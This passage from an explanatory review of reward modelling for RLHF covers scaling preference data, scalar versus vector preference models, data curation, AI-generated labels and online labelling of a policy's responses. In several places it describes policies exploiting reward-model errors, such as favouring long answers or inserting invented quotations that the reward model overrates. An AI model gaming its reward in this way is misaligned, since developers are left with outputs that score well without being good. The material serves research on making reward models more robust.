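| Subjective | Chatbot Arena votes, expert ratings, GPT-4's choices | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

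More data made reward models better at detecting definite mistakes, provided the model was large enough for the subject. It didn't make them better at predicting what people like, since the loss on the subjective tests soon stopped falling and sometimes rose.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the forum data and the subjective tests reward different styles. With more training, the reward models relied less on length. When forum users preferred the longer answer, the model ranked the pair correctly 82% of the time from early in training. When they preferred the shorter one, accuracy began at 57% and rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. These minority pairs separate length from quality, as the rare pairs did in the earlier two-feature example. But Chatbot Arena voters and GPT-4 tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers, so a model that stops favouring them may look worse on those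 tests.

Style can't be the whole explanation. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the human-labelled subjective tests, but more data still didn't improve results. Another possible cause is disagreement between people.

The best amount of data also depended on the judge. Wang and colleagues used the 72-billion-parameter model to pick the best of 256 responses, and AI judges then compared the chosen response with a reference answer. Results improved until about 10 million pairs on Arena Hard, whose judge is told to value concise answers, but peaked at 600,000 pairs on AlpacaEval, whose judge has no such instructions and tends to prefer longer answers.

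Forum data was more useful as preparation for training on ordinary preference data. The table shows the style-adjusted accuracy of 72-billion-parameter models trained on three such datasets, with and without prior training on the forum pairs.

| Preference dataset | Human votes, without forum data | Human votes, with forum data | Mathematics, without forum data | Mathematics, with forum data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
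| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | 64.8% | 66.7% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | 65.1% | 66.9% | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) | 68.1% | 68.9% | 79.4% | 83.0% |

Training first on 15 million forum pairs improved predictions of human votes less than replacing HelpSteer2 with RLHFlow, which has about 800,000 pairs. The datasets differ in more than size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra pairs. Still, a hundredfold increase in ordinary preference data came with a gain of 9 points in mathematics but only 3 points on human votes. Training on forum data first also lowered some scores. For example, the score of the model trained on UltraFeedback fell from 84.5% to 83.0% on RewardBench's harder chat questions.

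The forum mattered too. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 pairs scored 84% on RewardBench when the pairs came from StackExchange, 77% when they came from Reddit and 69% when they came from Quora. Training on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics site alone gave 83%, so preferences learned from even a narrow source can apply elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues measured loss and accuracy, while Aouad and colleagues measured the reward gained by optimising, so neither study directly tests the other's curve. Progress may also be less smooth than either curve. The training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model learning a better way to represent preferences, but they observed it in only one run.

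### Does a single score waste labels?

More labels might help so little because of how the reward model uses them. A general preference model estimates the chance that one response beats another without scoring each one separately, so it can fit any pattern of choices. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, argue that this flexibility requires more labels whenever a scalar reward would have been enough.

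One analysis covers m responses to one prompt, with n labels for every pair. For simplicity, it assumes that the chance of preferring response i to response j is ½ + rᵢ − rⱼ, where rᵢ and rⱼ are the true rewards. An unrestricted model estimates each chance from the n labels for that pair alone. A scalar model estimates a response's reward from the (m − 1)n labels for all the pairs that contain it. The upper bound on the largest error is higher for the unrestricted model than for the scalar model by a factor of order √m.

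If each of the 4,950 pairs of 100 responses has 100 labels, then with 95% confidence the unrestricted model's estimates are all within 25 percentage points of the truth, and the scalar model's are all within 4. The unrestricted model would need 37 times as many labels to match the scalar model's bound. These figures are upper bounds on the error, but the standard errors differ by a similar factor. When labellers are nearly evenly split, the standard error for a pair is 5 points with the unrestricted model and 0.7 with the scalar one.

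The example exaggerates the practical difference because the unrestricted model learns nothing about one pair from another. Practical general preference models are neural networks, which share features across pairs. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces one that gives each response a vector instead of a single number. In two dimensions, each response is a point on a circle and beats any response less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Three evenly spaced points then beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The network processes each response once, so comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 100 passes, whereas a model that processes two responses together would need 4,950.

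Zhang and colleagues compared their vector model with a scalar one on RewardBench. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison on RewardBench 2 and added a hybrid model that combines a scalar score difference with a vector term. All the models were trained on the same collection of about 80,000 pairs. The table shows the best result among the vector lengths tried, which slightly favours the newer designs.

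| Base model and test | Scalar | Vector | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, RewardBench | 74.9% | 82.3% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 90.6% | 91.9% | not tested |
| Gemma-2B, RewardBench 2 | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench 2 | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The vector models needed no more labels than the scalar ones to reach the same accuracy, but they gained little over them, except for the small model on the original RewardBench. Both benchmarks mostly test whether a right answer scores above wrong ones. A scalar model can represent that ordering, so the benchmarks don't test cyclic preferences.

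The results were less favourable to the vector model when Zhang and colleagues trained policies. With reward models built on Gemma-2B and an existing training method, the vector model's policy beat GPT-4 Turbo's answers 45.6% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the scalar model's policy. But its answers were longer, and after adjustment for length its win rate was 36.1%, against 40.0% for the scalar model's policy. One possible reason, based on Formenti and colleagues' argument, is that a less constrained model may leave more errors for a policy to exploit, but nobody has tested this here.

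### What a scalar model loses when preferences are cyclic

A scalar model can misrepresent preferences even when they contain no cycle. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a Bradley–Terry reward exists exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of responses. For instance, if people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the condition holds only if they prefer A to C 84% of the time. If they instead prefer A to C 70% of the time, the scalar model can still rank the three responses correctly, but it will get the probabilities wrong.

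No ranking can match preferences that form a cycle. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, the best-fitting scores are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Any strict ranking gets at least one of the three pairs wrong, so accuracy on complete cycles cannot exceed 67%. Zhang and colleagues created such cycles from UltraFeedback by changing which quality decided each pair, for example honesty for one and helpfulness for another. Their scalar models reached between 50% and 63% accuracy, while the vector model reached 100%.

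A pure vector model has the opposite weakness. In two dimensions, it cannot represent one excellent response that beats three others in a cycle. When the three are evenly spaced around the circle, they never all lie within the same half-turn, so no point on the circle can beat them all. Huang and colleagues prove that adding dimensions helps in some cases, but that for any fixed number of dimensions the problem remains for some cycles. Their hybrid avoids it by giving the excellent response a high enough scalar score.

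How much this matters depends on how often real preferences are cyclic, and the available counts come from language model judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, the cycle rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Noise alone could produce rates like these. If a judge picks at random within each pair of equally good responses, a quarter of the triples will form a cycle.

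In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024), removing cycles from preference data improved results on several tasks, which supports the noise explanation. The pipeline behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also treats cycles as inconsistencies to correct or give less weight.

Cycles can also arise without noise. Suppose a third of labellers rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each labeller is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that language models' apparently incoherent choices may similarly be a mixture of several coherent rankings. More labels per pair would remove cycles caused by noise, but would only measure cycles of this kind more precisely. A scalar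 model would still give A, B and C the same score.

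## Can better-chosen pairs or other data replace more human labels?

Extra pairs of the same kind bring smaller and smaller gains, so developers have looked for ways to learn more from each human label. They can correct existing pairs, choose more informative ones, or train on something other than a human choice between two responses.

### Correcting public data

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes the largest of these efforts. Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain text written by language models, and label quality varies widely.

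The team first worked through just under a million pairs in eight rounds. In each round, annotators checked some pairs by hand, and the team tested its current reward model on them. For every pair the model misranked, the team retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool, but it retrieved only one for a pair the model ranked correctly with 90% confidence. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked pairs as examples. The human labels reveal even the reward model's confident mistakes, which choosing pairs by its uncertainty would miss.

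The remaining tens of millions of pairs needed no human work. A filter compared their existing labels with rankings from the first-stage reward models and used language models to resolve many of the disagreements. This left 26 million pairs. In a sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed.

Fewer than 20 human annotators worked for about nine months at a reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week, making roughly 100,000 in all. To measure how much these judgements contributed, the team trained reward models on an early version of the data and averaged each model's scores over six benchmarks.

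| Treatment of the collected pairs | Starting data | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtering with human guidance, plus discarded pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the starting data gave almost no improvement. With filtering, about 290,000 pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

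The human labels were valuable partly because the annotators had help. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their checking raised the average score by 0.4 points. When they also had search engines, language models and written guidelines for each pair, it raised the score by 3.2 points. So the pipeline replaces many quick human labels with fewer slow, assisted ones.

Merging public datasets without this curation was much less effective. The team trained one reward model on each popular dataset and one on all of them together. The model trained on the merged data averaged 68.9 over seven benchmarks, slightly below the best single-dataset model (69.4) and far below the best model trained on the 26 million curated pairs (85.8). One likely reason is that the datasets apply conflicting standards. In early experiments, the team found that mixing opposite preferences led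 reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting.

The curated data also made reward models less sensitive to style. On the RM-Bench comparisons in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style, the best model reached 86.5% accuracy, compared with 46.6% for the 2024 leader. After reinforcement learning with one of the new reward models, a Llama policy averaged 40.9 on four chat tests, compared with 34.4 when the team used its older, larger reward model. But the training prompts came from the same pool as the preference pairs, so this experiment involved response shift with little prompt shift.

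Some of the benchmark gains may come from overlap between the training data and the benchmarks. The team removed pairs that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark prompt and later searched for shorter matches. But text matching can't remove overlap that comes from using the same or related models to build both datasets. GPT-4o helped label the training pairs and also wrote most of RM-Bench, and GPT-4 rated the responses in RMB, another of the benchmarks.

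Accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes is also surprisingly high. The model trained on the curated data reached 77.3%, while the best model trained on a single dataset, 100,000 votes from the same site, reached 69.4%. Individual users' votes are noisy, so 77.3% may be close to the highest accuracy possible. The team's own held-out human labels give some independent support, since the new model agreed with 81.2% of them and GPT-4o with 74.3%.

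### Small, carefully labelled datasets

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are hundreds of times smaller and use only human labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons, over four times as many as in HelpSteer2. The responses came from 17 language models. Annotators for science questions had relevant degrees, those for code had worked as software engineers, and those for languages other than English were fluent in them.

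Three to five people judged each pair. The team kept the three judgements that agreed most and dropped the pair if even these differed widely. This removes careless labels, but it also removes pairs on which people really disagree, so the high agreement in the final dataset is partly due to the filtering.

Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on several datasets. They tested the resulting models on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with one correct and one incorrect response. The HelpSteer pair counts include ties, which the team left out of training.

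| Training data | Pairs | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, wrong response more elaborate | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork's earlier dataset | 80,000 | 73.6% | 63.3% | 64.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | 9,125 | 77.3% | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| HelpSteer3, all | 40,476 | 78.5% | 71.9% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer3, English parts | 32,413 | 79.9% | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3, other languages | 8,063 | 82.4% | 80.0% | 69.4% |

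HelpSteer2 beat a dataset almost nine times its size. Skywork's comparison also supports careful labelling, since HelpSteer3 alone averaged 68.2, within a point of the score for all the public datasets combined.

Yet a reward model trained on all of HelpSteer3 did worse on RM-Bench than one trained on only its 8,063 non-English pairs, even though RM-Bench is in English. The model trained on the non-English pairs was less influenced by length and formatting, and RM-Bench gives such models higher scores. A model trained on only the code pairs did poorly on code benchmarks that count only correctness, probably because the annotators were told to consider comments and coding style as well.

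Accuracy on RM-Bench again did not predict which reward model would train the best policy. The starting policy scored 62.4 on Arena Hard, a chat test judged by a language model. Reinforcement learning raised this to 87.0 with the reward model for English but only to 69.8 with the one for other languages. A policy trained with an older reward model, which scored 70.7% on RM-Bench, reached 80.7. The comparison isn't entirely fair because each policy trained on its own reward model's prompts, so one trained mostly on non-English prompts but was tested in English.

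### Which pairs teach a reward model most?

A common way to make pairs is to sample N responses from one model and choose the best. The rejected response is either the worst or a random one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what a reward model learns from such pairs.

The result is simplest if the rejected response is a separate random sample. Training on unlimited data then gives

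r(x, y) = log [P_best(y | x) / P(y | x)] + c(x),

where P is the chance that the model writes y in a single sample, P_best is the chance that y is the best of N samples, and c(x) is a constant for each prompt. Let F(y) be the share of the model's responses that are no better than y. If every individual response is rare, P_best is close to N × F(y)^(N−1) × P, and the learned reward is approximately

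(N − 1) log F(y) + constant.

If the rejected response is instead the worst of N separate samples, the learned reward is approximately (N − 1) log [F(y) / (1 − F(y))] + constant. Both formulas rank all responses correctly, but the size of a score difference depends on where the two responses rank among the model's outputs, not on how much better one is.

The table applies the formulas to two pairs of responses, one at the 10th and 20th percentiles of quality and the other at the 90th and 99th.

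| N | 10th v. 20th, random rejected | 90th v. 99th, random rejected | 10th v. 20th, worst rejected | 90th v. 99th, worst rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| 16 | 10.4 | 1.4 | 12.2 | 36.0 |

When the rejected response in each pair is chosen at random, the learned reward separates poor responses from very poor ones more clearly than good responses from excellent ones. Improving a policy that already produces good responses requires telling good from excellent, and the reward gap between those two is much larger when the worst response is used as the rejected one.

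In practice, the preferred and rejected responses come from the same N candidates. The preferred one is then always better, so a model can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores, and no finite scores minimize the loss. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, if the scores are bounded, the learned score differences still approach those of the simpler case as N grows.

A larger N widens the margins, which makes the ranking easier to learn, but it lowers connectivity, the measure of coverage introduced earlier. Both responses in a pair come from the bottom half only if all N candidates do, which has a 1 in 4 chance for N = 2 and a 1 in 65,536 chance for N = 16. With a large N and the worst response as the rejected one, almost every pair compares an excellent response with a terrible one. Such data contain few comparisons between responses of similar quality, but a reward model must rank such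 responses when it scores samples from a single policy.

Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce, and a small N when labels are cheap and generating responses is the main cost. In simulations with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 points. On real prompts from UltraFeedback, the small N eventually matched the large N but never beat it. There, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2.

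The larger N needs a quarter as many pairs, so it saves human effort only if choosing the best of 16 responses takes less than four times as long as choosing the better of two. That seems plausible for pictures and much less so for long answers. Finding the best of N responses with a knockout tournament takes N − 1 pairwise comparisons, or 15 for N = 16. The paper gives the figure as log₂ N, which is the number of rounds.

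Developers can also change which responses go into the pool. The reward model learns a wider margin between two responses when the policy often writes responses of intermediate quality. For safety, this means including mediocre responses between harmful and acceptable ones. In an experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF, sampling more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. A strong policy that rarely writes mediocre responses may therefore be a poor source of safety pairs.

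In the UltraFeedback experiment, a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series labelled both the training and the test pairs. Accuracy therefore measures how well a new model recovers the Skywork model's preferences from noise-free labels. The best N might be different with human labels.

### Labels from AI models

A language model can label a new pair for far less money than a person can. This helps with both prompt shift and response shift, because a developer can afford to label pairs made from current user prompts and the policy's current responses. But the labelling model may itself be unreliable on unfamiliar text.

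*Skywork-Reward-V2* compared several labelling methods with its human-checked labels. Objective pairs have a clear answer, for example because one response contains a factual error.

| Labelling method | Agreement, objective pairs | Agreement, subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
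| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

Language models alone did worse than unaided people, especially on subjective pairs. The last two rows are harder to interpret because the people who made the reference labels also used language models and followed similar guidelines. In a separate test, filtering pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3.

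Datasets labelled by AI can still be useful for training. Reward models trained on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, averaged 68.8 over the seven benchmarks, slightly above the 68.2 for those trained on the human-labelled HelpSteer3. But HelpSteer3 did better on human votes (65.5% to 64.4%), while UltraFeedback did better on RMB, where GPT-4 had rated the responses (68.2% to 66.6%). The differences are small and the prompts differ too, but this is what one would expect if reward models learn the preferences of whoever labelled their data.

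Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 prefers its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. It also agrees with only 86% of the labels on the original RewardBench, which limits the quality of any dataset it produces. With more pairs from the same labeller, a reward model would reproduce these errors more closely. Newer models make better labellers, but a benchmark labelled by a related model could still hide errors the two models share.

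### Learning to tell policies apart

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, postpone preference labels until a reward model has learned something more general. Their method, POLAR, starts with responses from many different language models. The reward model reads a prompt with two responses and learns to give a higher score when both come from the same policy. For responses A₁ and A₂ from one policy and B from another, the loss is

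−log σ(r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B)).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with "more similar" in place of "preferred". Nobody has to judge quality, because the developer knows which model wrote each response. In scaling experiments with up to 54 billion tokens of such data, the loss fell smoothly but slowly as model size increased. The fitted curve implies that doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 3%.

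People then rank three responses to each of a smaller set of prompts. The best response becomes the reference, and the model learns to score the second-best as closer to the reference than the worst is. POLAR also needs a reference answer when it scores a new response, so it is not a scalar reward model in the usual sense.

POLAR addresses response shift by training the model on outputs from many policies before it learns any preferences. The reference also helps with prompt shift by giving the model an example of a good answer to an unfamiliar question. On science and technology questions in RMB, POLAR reached 81.0% accuracy, compared with 54.8% for the best of five conventional reward models. But POLAR had the top-ranked response as its reference and only had to choose between the second and third. The other models also received the reference if that improved their scores, but they had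 not been trained to use one.

The pre-training does not explain this high accuracy, because models that skipped it and learned only from the human rankings did about as well on the preference tests. Dou and colleagues found that pre-training helped in reinforcement learning, where they averaged a policy's results over 20 benchmarks.

| Reward model used to train the policy | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
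|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Human rankings only | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Human rankings and reference answers | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Human rankings, reference answers and pre-training | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Pre-training added 3.2 points for the smaller reward model and 2.4 for the larger one. The policy scored 56.4 when trained to imitate the reference answers directly, so access to good answers alone does not explain the gains.

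The models that supply POLAR's data have a large influence on what it rewards. Training it to tell policies apart encourages attention to stylistic habits, which may be unrelated to quality. If a language model writes the reference answers, POLAR may also favour that model's style and score a correct response lower for taking a different approach. RMB could hide this bias because it uses the response that GPT-4 rated highest as the reference.

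### Written critiques

A label records which response the annotator preferred but not why. In the earlier length example, labels alone could not show whether annotators preferred responses for their length or their correctness. A note such as "the second answer gets the date wrong" would show this immediately.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such notes to train a generative reward model, which writes a critique of two responses and then names the better one. The paper finds that these models often give the correct verdict with a flawed critique. On HelpSteer3 pairs, this was true of 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of those from a smaller specialised judge.

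Their training method uses reinforcement learning. A wrong verdict gets a reward of 0 and a correct one gets 1, plus a bonus if the critique makes the same main points as a human critique of the same pair. GPT-5 mini decides whether the two critiques match, and it judged 86% of the critiques correctly on 49 examples that the researchers labelled by hand.

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques, all from HelpSteer3. For the rest, the researchers trained a second model to predict the bonus. When they trained it only once, its accuracy declined as the judge's critiques changed, which is another example of response shift. Updating it throughout training kept it accurate.

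The 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for the same model trained on labels alone. (The paper reports an average of 64.8%, but its individual results average 63.4%.) Two of the benchmarks, HelpSteer3 and LitBench (a creative-writing dataset), also supplied training data. The gain was 2.0 points on the other five, so the overlap between training and test sources does not explain it.

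The benefit is small. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model averaged 68.7% on the same benchmarks. Critiques seem to matter more in policy training. AI judges preferred the policy trained with the critique-based judge in 52% of comparisons and the other policy in 39%, even though the first policy's answers were shorter.

Critiques add no new prompts or responses, so they do not directly address either kind of shift. They help a model choose among explanations that fit the labels equally well, and a better explanation should apply to more kinds of text. The critiques come from HelpSteer3's annotators, whose reasons may differ from those of other groups. GPT-5 mini also influences what the judge learns, because a valid point earns the bonus only if GPT-5 mini finds it in the human critique.

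## Does labelling the current policy's responses solve the problem?

The most direct remedy for response shift is to sample responses from the current policy, have people compare them, and retrain the reward model with the new labels. This corrects the errors that the policy has begun to exploit, because the responses that trigger those errors become common. In the earlier example, only about two in 10,000 of the starting policy's pairs contained an invented quotation. If reinforcement learning puts one in half of all responses, half of the new pairs will compare a response that has one with a response that doesn't, and a few hundred labels can reveal the error.

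Waiting too long to collect labels makes them less useful again. Once 99% of responses contain an invented quotation, only 2 pairs in 100 include one response with an invented quotation and one without, and at 100% none do. Developers can avoid this by pairing the current policy's responses with those of other policies.

### Weekly updates and large batches

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large test at Anthropic. Crowdworkers produced the comparisons behind HH-RLHF by chatting with policies of up to 52 billion parameters and picking the better of two replies at each turn. The helpfulness comparisons came in three stages.

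| Source of the responses | Comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, without preference training | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-N from the starting policy, usually with N = 16 | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained with reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 67% |

The third stage lasted about five weeks. Roughly once a week, the team added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model, and trained a new policy against it. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so the team let crowdworkers talk to several versions of the policy at once.

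To check that the benefit didn't come just from more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. The first policy's reward model learned only from first-stage comparisons. The second's learned from about 15,000 comparisons each of responses from the starting policy, best-of-N samples from that policy, and responses from newer policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. However, two thirds of its data still came from the starting policy, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of labelling the newest policies' responses. The crowdworkers may also have become better at the task during the project.

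Meta used the same approach with far more labels. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 human comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches that grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. Annotators wrote their own prompts, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and recorded how strong their preference was. Meta trained five successive policies and collected new labels before each round because it had found that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on responses from a policy not represented in its training data.

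Meta published no comparison with a policy trained without these updates. The number of labels, the difficulty of the prompts and the quality of the responses all rose together, so the project shows that the method works at scale but not how much the fresh responses contributed. Learning only from the second policy's best responses also made the third policy worse at writing rhyming poems, which Meta fixed by bringing back the best responses from earlier versions.

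Repeated collection has since become normal practice. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new preference labels, and prompts that became harder as the model improved. Meta trained the reward model on all the labels collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems seldom run RLHF as a single pass, and Lambert writes that developers collect preferences on the assumption that on-policy data is better.

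### Why fresh pairs can be worth more than old ones

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for that assumption. It analyses DPO for a policy whose log-probabilities depend linearly on known features. Let C measure how poorly the starting policy's responses cover the differences that matter for the ideal policy. (C is the inverse of connectivity, the coverage measure introduced earlier, in the worst case for a policy at a given distance from the ideal one.) A developer who only has pairs from the starting policy needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case to reduce the error in the weights to ε, while one who labels new responses after each update needs about C × log(1/ε).

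Ignoring constant factors, that is 4 million comparisons against 30,000 when C = 10,000 and ε = 0.05. The saving comes from coverage that improves from one batch to the next. A first batch of about C comparisons moves the policy partway towards the ideal one. Its new responses cover the important differences better, so the next batch reduces the error further. The advantage shrinks for very small errors, because averaging out the noise in the labels takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons even with perfect coverage.

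This argument assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that some setting of the weights gives the ideal policy. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) examines what can go wrong when these assumptions fail. Training pushes the policy toward responses that the current reward model overrates, and those responses then become training data for the next reward model. In small simulations, this loop could reinforce the errors instead of correcting them. Failure was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true preferences, and a larger reward model often helped considerably.

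Gauthier and colleagues' remedy adjusts each response's reward by an estimate of how the next update will change it, so the policy gains less from responses that the reward model currently overrates. They tested it on a policy with 1 billion parameters over 500 rounds, with another language model supplying the preferences. Excluding ties, the adjusted policy beat an ordinary iterated one in 55% of an AI judge's comparisons, or 63% when the adjustment used the true preferences, which a developer would not have. They updated only the reward model's final layer, which makes misspecification likely. They also did not compare either policy with one trained on a fixed reward model, so their results don't show that fresh labels are worse than none.

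### Four procedures with the same labels

If fresh responses are more informative, updating more often should save labels. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy that had only undergone supervised fine-tuning. Instead of human labellers, they used a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It scored both responses, then chose the preferred response at random using the Bradley–Terry probabilities from its scores, so the labels were noisy, unlike those in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

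There were 200,000 training prompts, with one choice for each, in batches of 64. The researchers compared four procedures.

| Procedure | Pair shown to the simulated labeller | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two random responses from the starting policy | Once, after all the choices |
| Periodic | Two random responses from the latest policy | Every 25,600 choices, retraining both models from their initial weights |
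| Online | Two of 16 responses from the current policy, chosen at random | Every 64 choices, adjusting both models slightly |
| Online with uncertainty | The two of 16 responses whose comparison is most uncertain | Every 64 choices, adjusting both models slightly |

In the online procedures, each batch of choices first changes the reward model, by a gradient step on the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The updated reward model then trains the policy. For a pair of responses y and y′, let p be the probability that the reward model gives to y being preferred. The update changes the log-probability of y in proportion to

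p − ½ + ε,

where ε is a small positive constant that the researchers call an "affirmative nudge". The algorithm uses each pair in both orders. If p is 0.8 and ε is, say, 0.02, the better response gets a push of +0.32 and the worse one a push of −0.28. Without ε the pushes would be +0.30 and −0.30.

Without this small nudge, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version also avoided the collapse, but gave a worse policy. Asghari and colleagues demonstrate the effect but don't explain it. One possible reason is that lowering the probability of a sampled response raises the probability of other text, some of it much worse, and the nudge makes the upward updates slightly stronger than the downward ones.

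The update also includes a KL penalty towards a running average of the policy's own weights. Like the moving reference point described earlier, this penalty doesn't limit how far the policy can move in total.

The reward model lets the policy learn from responses that nobody has compared. For each labelled prompt, the algorithm also trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses. It then does something similar for another 64 prompts, using only the reward model's scores. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model, it did somewhat better than with offline training but much worse than with their online method.

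### Choosing the pair that the reward model is least sure about

The fourth procedure depends on identifying where the reward model is uncertain, which a single score can't show. A predicted preference of 50% may mean that two responses are equally good, or that the model hasn't learned which is better. Asghari and colleagues therefore added an ensemble of 100 small scoring networks, which all take the same internal state of the main reward model as input. The ensemble increases the model's size by less than 5%.

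Each member of the ensemble combines a network with fixed random weights and a network trained on the choices. The fixed networks make the members' scores differ at first. As labels arrive, training brings the scores closer together for responses like those already compared, but they still differ for unfamiliar ones. Only the main score updates the shared part of the model and trains the policy.

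For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. Each of the 100 ensemble members predicts the chance that one response in a pair will be preferred, and the algorithm selects the pair whose predictions have the largest variance. If half the members predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16. If they all predict 50%, it is zero. The algorithm therefore avoids pairs for which every member predicts about 50%, as well as pairs for which every member gives the same response a high chance of being preferred.

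In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between them would give the reward model almost no information. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

### A tenfold gain, and a projected thousandfold one

The uncertainty-guided procedure needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The win rate is the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the simulated labeller would prefer the trained policy's response to the starting policy's. All three procedures that used fresh responses beat offline training.

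This tenfold gain can't be credited to fresh responses alone, because the offline procedure also lacked the affirmative nudge and trained its policy on random pairs instead of the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Comparing periodic with offline training better isolates the effect of fresh responses, since the two differ mainly in which policy wrote the responses.

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need only 1 million labels to match offline training on 1 billion. To get this figure, they fitted the curve

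w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to each procedure's win rate, where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants. The win rate is 50% at n = a and approaches 100% as n grows, faster if b is larger. Setting the two curves equal shows that the matching number of offline labels grows as n^(b₁/b₂), where b₁ belongs to the uncertainty-guided procedure and b₂ to the offline one. Going from a tenfold gain at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold gain at 1 million requires b₁ to be about 2.2 times b₂. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at 1 million labels would be about 230-fold.

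Unlike the measured tenfold gain, the thousandfold gain is a projection that extends the offline curve from 200,000 labels to 1 billion, a factor of 5,000. It also assumes that offline training would eventually win almost every comparison. If missing coverage made its win rate level off earlier, no number of offline labels would match the online method, and the ratio would have no meaning. The online curve could level off too.

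The gain was measured on only one 9-billion-parameter policy, using preference choices from a simulated labeller. The same labeller judged the final policies, and like any gold model, it may disagree with people. The training and test prompts came from a single internal pool, so the experiment did not test prompt shift.

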